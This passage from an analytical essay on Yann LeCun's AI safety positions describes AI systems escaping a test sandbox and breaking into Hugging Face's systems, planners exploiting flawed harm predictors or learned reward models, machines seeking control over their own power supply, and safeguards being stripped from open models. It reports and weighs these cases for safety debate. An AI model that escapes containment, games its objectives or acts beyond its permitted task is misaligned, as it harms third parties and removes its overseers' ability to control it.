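Here, s is a state of the world, f is the world model, and C combines the intrinsic cost and the critic's estimate. The machine carries out the first action or first few actions, then plans again. A guardrail is an extra cost term or a constraint that every plan must satisfy, whatever the task.

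An objective-driven machine has an advantage over an LLM, whose developers can only train it to make bad answers unlikely. The objective-driven machine checks the predicted results of each plan before it acts, and a clever prompt can't remove a constraint that is part of its planning code. Engineers could also inspect the predictions and scores behind a decision. But the guardrail's guarantee is only as reliable as those predictions.

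Suppose the machine scores each plan by its task cost plus 100 times its predicted harm, then picks the plan with the lowest score. Plan A is quick but harmful, and the harm predictor misses nearly all of the harm. Plan B is slower and safe.

| | Task cost | Predicted harm | True harm | Machine's score | Score using true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 52 |
| Plan B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

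The machine chooses plan A. A rule against any plan with a predicted harm above 0.01 wouldn't help, because A would pass. Multiplying predicted harm by more than 3,000 would make the machine choose B, but the engineers would have to know about the error to choose that number. No multiplier helps with a harmful plan whose predicted harm is zero.

Better planning can make this worse. If one plan in a million is a harmful shortcut that the predictor wrongly rates as harmless, a machine that picks plans at random will hardly ever choose one. But a machine that compares ten million plans will find about ten such shortcuts and rank them near the top, because they seem to require little effort and do no harm.

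### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work. But he objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost.

LeCun's paper suggests ingredients including pain, hunger and curiosity, and Byrnes argues that each could lead a machine to seek control. If a machine is penalized for low battery charge and people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. The suggestions are also in tension with what LeCun told the BBC years before, that there would be no Terminator because robots would not be built with human drives, including hunger and self-preservation. An engineer could leave hunger out, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all. He also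 thinks useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, cause the same problem.

The paper also proposes social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. LeCun gives no method for this, so Byrnes tries to supply one. People would rate each frame of video from the robot's cameras for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain, or praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

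A machine could get a high score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also find that videos with certain strange textures score higher than any real person's happiness. This can happen because the network learned from ordinary scenes, while the planner searches for whatever scores best, including scenes unlike any the raters saw. The critic can make a similar mistake when it estimates the cost of a new kind of plan.

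In 2019, Bengio had anticipated part of this problem with a fixed judge such as LeCun's intrinsic cost. LeCun had suggested that if a machine became too clever for people to set its objectives, another powerful AI could set them, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which judges whether a generator's images look real. Bengio replied that training a generator against a *fixed* discriminator doesn't work, because the generator settles on a narrow kind of output that the discriminator rates as real.

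In a passage that Byrnes quotes, LeCun says the intrinsic cost module must be closed to learning and to outside modification so that the machine's behaviour can't drift. But in 2019 his main answer to Russell was that people could quickly change a bad objective. The configurator can still adjust how the cost applies to a task, and engineers could presumably install a new module between versions. But LeCun needs to explain how they can correct the intrinsic cost if nobody outside may modify it.

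Others have suggested fixes. One reply to Byrnes proposed a separate module that would track how far a plan served the machine's own needs rather than people's, and make the machine plan again if the balance looked unusual. Its proposer admitted that this module could also fail, or the machine could tamper with it. Another suggestion was to test machines in hostile simulations and have a supervising system stop any suspicious plan. This would catch some errors, but the supervisor would also have to recognise harmful plans.

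Byrnes hasn't shown that the problem is insoluble. Most people care about others, so some mechanism for producing that concern must exist, and he is working to find it. A warehouse robot can do only a limited number of things, so engineers may be able to test nearly everything that matters. Byrnes's objection is much more serious for a machine that can invent technology, because its best-scoring plan may be one that nobody thought to test. LeCun's hope that such a machine can be made safe is reasonable, but his paper doesn't justify confidence in it.

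### Jet engines and second chances

LeCun doesn't think anyone needs to solve these problems in advance. After OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would try to solve alignment within four years, he tweeted that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that engineers make them reliable by continuous refinement. In the Facebook thread he had conceded that there would be mistakes, as there were when early jetliners lost their wings.

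Some people who take existential risk seriously agree with much of this. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who counts himself among them, calling the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" they have made. The post's author replies in a comment there that developers might make an LLM 99.99 percent reliable at one task in one situation, but that it can still go badly wrong in a strange one. Jet engines also encounter strange conditions, but engineers understand the physics well enough to know what to test for.

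Investigators can also examine a crashed airliner without interference from other aircraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence.

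Yudkowsky and LeCun argued on Twitter in spring 2023, an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*. LeCun cited corporations, which he considers superhuman entities that societies already control through law. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations are superhuman in the relevant way. He wrote that people "scale very poorly", and that all of Meta's employees together might not surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. Mowshowitz added that the record of corporate law was not reassuring, since the East India Company had acquired armies and ruled a large share of the world's population.

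That history partly fits LeCun's account, because societies did eventually bring the company under control. But it took a very long time, and the company's subjects outlived it. Trial and error works only when people notice the failures, survive them and can still undo them. LeCun thinks weak machines will fail in ways people can correct before strong ones exist. Yudkowsky thinks a machine might behave well while it is weak and fail only once it can overpower people, so people would draw the wrong lesson from earlier tests.

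LeCun also tweeted around then that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make the machines safe, and "we won't deploy them". That would be the worst outcome only if builders always recognised an unsafe machine, never deployed one, and could test it without harm.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to test its models without causing harm. The models got out of their restrictions during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, according to EconoTimes' *How an OpenAI safety test became a real-world cyberattack* (2026). Holding back a release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during internal testing.

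LeCun blames the leaky sandboxes, and others have reached a similar view. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents were not properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are. But the incident alarmed people inside the industry too. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that its aftermath made the debates at an AI conference in Berkeley that October more urgent, and that several speakers there suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.)

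The two explanations are compatible. Better containment would probably have stopped these agents, which is a good reason to build it. But when LeCun says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", he is describing something close to Russell's coffee robot. OpenAI presumably didn't ask them to attack another company. They crossed a boundary their makers had meant to keep in place because they were pursuing a task, and they didn't need any urge to dominate to do so. The incident is weaker evidence for the rest of instrumental convergence, since breaking into a server is very different from resisting shutdown or trying to take over.

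It is also the kind of early, survivable failure that LeCun expects engineers to learn from, though it is less clear whether they are learning fast enough. By August 8, TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* (2026) was describing a month in which every leading model seemed to have escaped its constraints and attacked somebody. LeCun's analogy with jet engines will look much better if such escapes become rare while models continue to improve, and worse if every new generation gets out of the sandbox built for the last one. Neither result would be much evidence about objective-driven AI, because these agents were built on LLMs.

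## The case for open models and the objections to it

LeCun has long argued, as he told a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in 2023, that "the way to make the technology safe is to actually make it open". Meta was then giving away Llama, its family of LLMs. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he accepted that some models should stay proprietary. He wanted open basic models, on top of which companies could sell closed products. But giving powerful models away looks reckless after OpenAI's agents broke out of a laboratory that was trying to contain them.

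### Infrastructure and the free press

LeCun expects companies to share basic LLMs and compete on what they build with them, because, he said, a basic LLM is of little use until somebody adapts it to a particular job. He also told the senators that the internet's infrastructure began as commercial software and that open platforms won because they were safer and easier to customise.

The other part of LeCun's case for open models is political. He expects AI assistants to mediate everyone's dealings with the digital world within a decade or two, and to become the main store of human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He argued that no single company could represent all the world's languages and cultures, so he wanted very large numbers of people to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia. He has often compared this to the need for a free and diverse press.

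The political worry is a good one, but open weights are only a partial remedy. Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article, but people outside Meta could only retrain their own copies of Llama, not change what went into the original. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, made LeCun its chief science adviser in April 2026. It acknowledged in its announcement that open weights had widened access, but that a model's maker usually still decides its training data and objectives.

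The prediction is weaker because volunteers can improve the Linux operating system a few lines at a time, while training a leading LLM takes a huge amount of money at once. An open one exists only if somebody pays to train it and then gives it away. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, accepted the comparison for internet protocols but was less convinced about powerful models. He preferred to keep those on the developer's servers, where researchers could still use them and the developer could enforce rules.

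### How much does an open model help an attacker?

Misuse uplift is how much more harm a person can do with a model than with the tools and information already available. LeCun told the senators that open LLMs had been around for three years before Llama and that the harm "has not materialized so far". He also said that, before releasing Llama 2, Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, spent thousands of hours trying to provoke dangerous answers, and let friendly hackers attack the model.

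Two months earlier, Amodei had told another committee why such precautions might not be enough. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that a company running a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a user, or change what the model will do. Once the weights are public, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Bengio added that training a large model might cost $100 million, but that anyone could retune a released one for very little money, for example to behave like an internet troll. He wanted governments to stop further releases of large pretrained models. He also repeated Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if nuclear bombs were software.

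Meta had already shown how hard it is to take a release back. It gave the first Llama only to vetted researchers, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

The fact that an open release can't be undone matters only if the model is dangerous, and Amodei told the senators that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". He was worried about the next two to three years, when he saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. So in 2023 he and LeCun disagreed much more about future models than about Llama 2.

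The best experiment since then gives LeCun some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that resembled the work of building a virus. They randomly assigned some to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

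That was four people against five, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on finishing the whole set. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So these models may have helped a little or not at all, but they didn't turn novices into competent virologists. The trial doesn't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, or how much any model helps somebody who already has training.

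Anthropic is more concerned about newer models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for non-novel weapons. This is the company's judgement of its own product, not a measurement of harm. But the best open models are only some months behind the best closed ones. If Anthropic is right, people may soon be able to download a model with similar abilities and use it without anyone monitoring them.

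Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. That should be harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the rest probably comes from the model's skill at programming, which no developer will want to remove.

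LeCun's other answer is that defenders will win, because there are "considerably more good people" than bad ones and they have more education and resources. He pointed to the AI that Meta uses to take down terrorist propaganda. This argument works when defenders can respond quickly and survive the attacks they miss. A propaganda filter can miss one item in a hundred and still be good, but a single engineered pandemic that got through would be a catastrophe. Computer security is somewhere in between, because a model that finds a flaw can help the owner fix it, but many owners are slow to install the fix. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman and LeCun's toughest questioner that day, granted that having more friendly hackers test a model was a reason for openness.

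The machines LeCun wants to build would make this problem worse. An engineer with a downloaded copy could delete the guardrails from the planning code in an afternoon, so guardrails can't make such a machine safe to release. LeCun would have to show that well-behaved machines could reliably stop the altered ones, or keep the most capable machines closed, an option he left open in his statement to the Senate.

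### Regulating products or models

LeCun wants governments to regulate products and leave research and development alone. When Warner asked whether to trust the companies to test their own models, LeCun said "that's why we have regulations" when a product goes on the market, and gave driver-assistance systems and medical image analysis as examples. In his written statement, though, he welcomed common standards for the transparency and testing of models, and praised the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House.

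California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated the models themselves. The bill's thresholds were a training cost of $100 million and 10^26 computing operations, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would also have covered modified versions on which someone had spent at least $10 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A later summary by the California State Assembly also lists risk assessments and third-party audits as requirements. Developers would have been liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate safety measures.

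LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", a remark that Lovely (2024) quoted in an article critical of the industry's lobbying. Fortune (2024) reported that Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. Hinton endorsed it, and VentureBeat reported that LeCun publicly rebuked the bill's supporters the next day. Bengio (2024) called the bill a "bare minimum" and pointed out that developers would assess their own risks.

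The clearest problem for open models was the shutdown rule, since no company can switch off copies on other people's computers. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener had limited the rule to models in the developer's possession and had freed developers from responsibility for versions altered so much that they were effectively different models.

If somebody spent far less than $10 million stripping out a model's safeguards, the original developer might still have had to answer for the result. The AI Alliance argued that such burdens would discourage open-source development, and for the largest models it was probably right. But Bengio had warned the Senate about this kind of cheap retuning, so a bill that didn't cover it would have left much of the danger unaddressed. The two sides disagreed about whether that danger was big enough to justify fewer open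 releases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, as LeCun had wanted. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) partly agreed with LeCun, criticising the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he also objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones, and acting on that objection would bring more open models under regulation. Newsom didn't share LeCun's view of the risk. He rejected the idea that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

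Regulating uses instead also leaves gaps. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) recommended controls on AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Those controls make sense for a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but they would do little about a criminal who secretly downloads a model. They also would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before there was any product to regulate.

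### Who gains from alarm

LeCun has accused his opponents of using fear to protect their businesses since at least 2023. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He told Hinton and Bengio's side they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported that he considered control of AI by a few companies the most dangerous outcome.

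In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded on X with an urgent call for AI regulation. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said they were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. The hackers had used a closed model, and the failure of its safeguards gives LeCun's position some support. But the incident also partly supports Amodei, because Anthropic noticed the misuse and could ban the accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

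A year later LeCun went further, saying in a post that Amodei had been hyping dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic to keep control of dogma. His point about GPT-2 has some force, because OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, released the model in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse, and it looks harmless today. The comparison with printing is less convincing, because a model can break into a computer itself, whereas a book can only explain how.

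Amodei had not publicly responded to the post when Faisal wrote, but he had addressed the main charge that July, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Anthropic wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Amodei's 2023 testimony fits this account. He asked for tests before release, while Bengio, at the same hearing, proposed an end to releasing large models.

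However, if testers have to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards, the model could fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities passes. Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, would benefit because every company that adopts an open model is a potential customer lost, so LeCun is right that Amodei has a motive.

But Amodei's motive affects only how much we should trust his word. If he would issue the same warnings whether or not open models were dangerous, his warnings aren't evidence either way. We need trials like Hong's to settle whether the models are dangerous. The motive also can't explain the similar warnings from Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who had no chatbot company to protect. In his 2023 post, LeCun treated them as useful to the lobbyists, which doesn't answer their arguments.

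His own interests deserve the same scrutiny. He testified to the Senate as an executive of Meta, which made its money from advertising and could afford to give away what OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to sell. AMI Labs doesn't sell LLMs either, so free LLMs cost it nothing and take business from its rivals. It will be easier to judge how committed he is to open models when AMI Labs has a valuable model of its own and must decide whether to release the weights.

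### From Llama to Project Tapestry

LeCun credits Llama 2 with jump-starting the modern AI industry. Meta called it open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission and restricted what people could do with the model. Meta also released the weights without the training data, so "open weights" is the accurate description.

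Meta then became less enthusiastic about open models. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in December Bloomberg reported that its next major model might be closed. LeCun had argued for years that openness was good for everyone, but the comparison with Linux is weak here because a single company decided whether Llama stayed open, according to what it saw as its own interest.

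In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at reasoning. LeCun wrote that the lesson was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones," not that China was overtaking the United States. He added that DeepSeek had built on open work, including Llama. He was right that ideas and tools had spread, but almost two years later the strongest models are still proprietary.

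China's success also weakens LeCun's argument to the Senate that if the United States released its models, it would improve them faster than its adversaries could build on them. In Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. American companies still lead overall, but with closed models.

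LeCun now hopes that many institutions can together pay for what Meta once gave away. Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026, aims to train a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each participant receives a copy of the model and trains it on its own data. It then sends back only the changes to the weights. In the simplest version, if w is the shared set of weights and participant i ends up with wᵢ, the next shared model is

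w_new = w + Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − w)

where pᵢ is the share of influence given to participant i, and the shares add up to 1. Everybody then receives the new model and the cycle repeats. Participants can also keep private versions adapted to their own languages, laws and values.

Simply averaging participants' updates can throw away what they have learned. If two equal participants change the same weight by +0.4 and −0.4, the average change is zero. Exchanging updates more often keeps their copies of the model closer together but requires more communication. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, on a meeting in Paris in May 2026, Dean Wampler of IBM argued that the project would need more than averaging. Maintainers would have to review each update, record it, and be able to undo it. But nobody can tell what an update does by reading its numbers, so maintainers will have to test the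 resulting model. An old update is also hard to undo once others have trained on top of it.

Updates can also leak information about the data behind them, which would defeat the purpose for a hospital or a ministry. On the technical site, *Project Tapestry*, the AI Alliance assigns this problem to a provisional working group, which is to consider methods such as adding noise to the updates or combining them so that nobody sees any one participant's contribution.

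The workshop's first technical milestones included a demonstration of adapting a model to a different culture and an exchange of weight updates between at least two participants. These are sensible first steps, but completing them would show only that the mechanism works on a small scale, not that dozens of institutions with different computers, laws and aims can keep up with a single company that trains everything in one place.

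Tapestry also plans to begin with an existing open-weights model and switch to its own when it has enough data and computing power. The project is meant to free countries from dependence on a few companies, but it will at first depend on one of them, quite possibly a Chinese one. It also can't count on Chinese companies to keep giving away their best models. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights.
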